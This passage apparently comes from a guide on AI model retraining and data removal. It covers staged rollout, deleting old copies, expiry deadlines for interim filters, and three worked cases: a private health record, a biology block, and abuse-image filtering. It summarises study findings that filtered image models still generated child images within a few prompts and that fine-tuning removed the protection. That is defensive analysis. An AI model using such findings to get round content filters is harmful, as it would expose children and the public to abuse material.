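The developer can move traffic to the retrained model in steps, for example 1%, then 10%, then all of it, checking for failures at each step. The old model's filters have to stay ready until the last step is safely over, because engineers may need to switch back. Business customers often fix their products to one version, so the developer may have to enforce the update terms in their contracts. CNIL also recommends announcing updates publicly, so that people like Hale can see how far the developer has carried out their requests.

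Once nobody uses the old model, the developer should delete every copy not under legal hold. The inventory of copies has to include compressed versions, fine-tuned versions made for customers, copies on partners' servers and any smaller model trained on the old model's answers. That smaller model may have learned the record too, so staff should run the same tests on it. They log each deletion with the file's hash and keep the sealed checkpoint where it is until the lawyers release it.

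The developer should then decide separately whether to keep each interim control. The record should give the evidence, the harm the control still prevents, how it hinders innocent users, who made the decision and when someone will review it. The developer can remove a filter if it exists only for content that the tests show is gone from the model, but should keep it if the product could get the content elsewhere, such as from a web search. For the first month after lifting a filter, the developer can leave it recording matches without blocking them, to detect any return of the content.

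### How interim controls become permanent

A good filter makes delaying retraining look harmless. A manager who can launch a new product by accepting about six more leaks over 60 days may well choose the launch, and make the same choice two months later.

| What goes wrong | How it usually happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining slips | Another project takes the machines | Permission to serve the old model expires on the planned date |
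| The removal list is lost | A new team builds a new data system | Training can't start without the current list, and planted test entries show whether the search works |
| Nobody owns the filter | The person who built it changes jobs | A named owner and deputy, with an alert if either post is empty for a week |
| An old version stays on sale | A large customer asks for more time | An end date in the contract, after which the servers reject requests |

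The expiry date should apply to the model's permission to run. If it applied to the filter instead, strangers would be able to see Hale's record again if the developer missed the date. The deployment system should block the old model from loading after the date unless someone outside the product team has signed an extension. One extension of up to 30 days seems reasonable, and the developer should send the reason for it to Hale and the regulator. If the developer also misses the extended date, it should withdraw the model.

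The developer can keep a smaller or older model ready that never contained the content, and move users to it when the withdrawal date passes. Companies will object that withdrawal punishes millions of users for a scheduling problem, but that objection is weaker if users still have a service. The developer has to test the replacement well before the date, since nobody in the company will believe a threat to withdraw a product that has no substitute.

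The planted entries take little work to set up. Staff add a few invented medical records to both the raw data and the removal list, then check that none reaches the training run. If one does, the search has failed, and staff find out before spending months on a model.

### Closing the three cases

In Case A, the developer finishes on September 28 if the new model passes. It moves users to the new model, writes to Hale with the results and lifts any remaining block on his name. The general rule against giving out private people's health information stays, because the model can still find such information on the web. Hale's entry stays on the removal list as hashes and addresses, and the developer keeps the old checkpoint sealed until the lawyers decide what to do with it. The developer should tell Hale about both, since each still holds some record of him.

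Case B may never close. The same specialists put the same questions to the new model with its filters off. If the model scores below the published threshold, the developer can relax the biology block in stages. If it doesn't, which the Kimi result makes quite likely, the developer should stop calling the block temporary and give it a permanent budget, an owner and regular outside tests, along with a permanent way for vetted researchers to bypass it. Filtering the data was still worth doing if it lowered the score, because the weights would then be less useful to a thief.

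In Case C, the developer has to do more than remove the illegal images. Because an image model can combine subjects, child-protection groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. In a dataset with 100 million such pictures, 6 million would remain.

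Creţu and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and prompted them for images of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for abuse images. At most 12 prompts were needed to get such an image with high probability. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so filtering had some effect, but further training on pictures of children removed that protection. The filtered models also became worse at generating harmless subjects such as playgrounds. They conclude that this filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

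The developer in Case C could exclude adult sexual images instead, which would make a general image model less limited. But definitions of such images are vague, and Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce some after its developers tried to exclude them. Whichever images it excludes, the developer will still need filters on requests and outputs, and it shouldn't publish the weights.

The developer also has to check any parts it reuses. An image model has one part that reads the prompt, one that converts pictures to and from a compressed form, and one that does the drawing. Developers usually retrain only the drawing part and use ready-made versions of the others. If either of those came from a model trained on the contaminated dataset, the new model isn't free of that dataset. Before it goes into service, the new model also needs the written legal approval and authorised tests that the old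 one lacked. The old model never returns to service, and the developer hands over or destroys its weights as the authorities direct.
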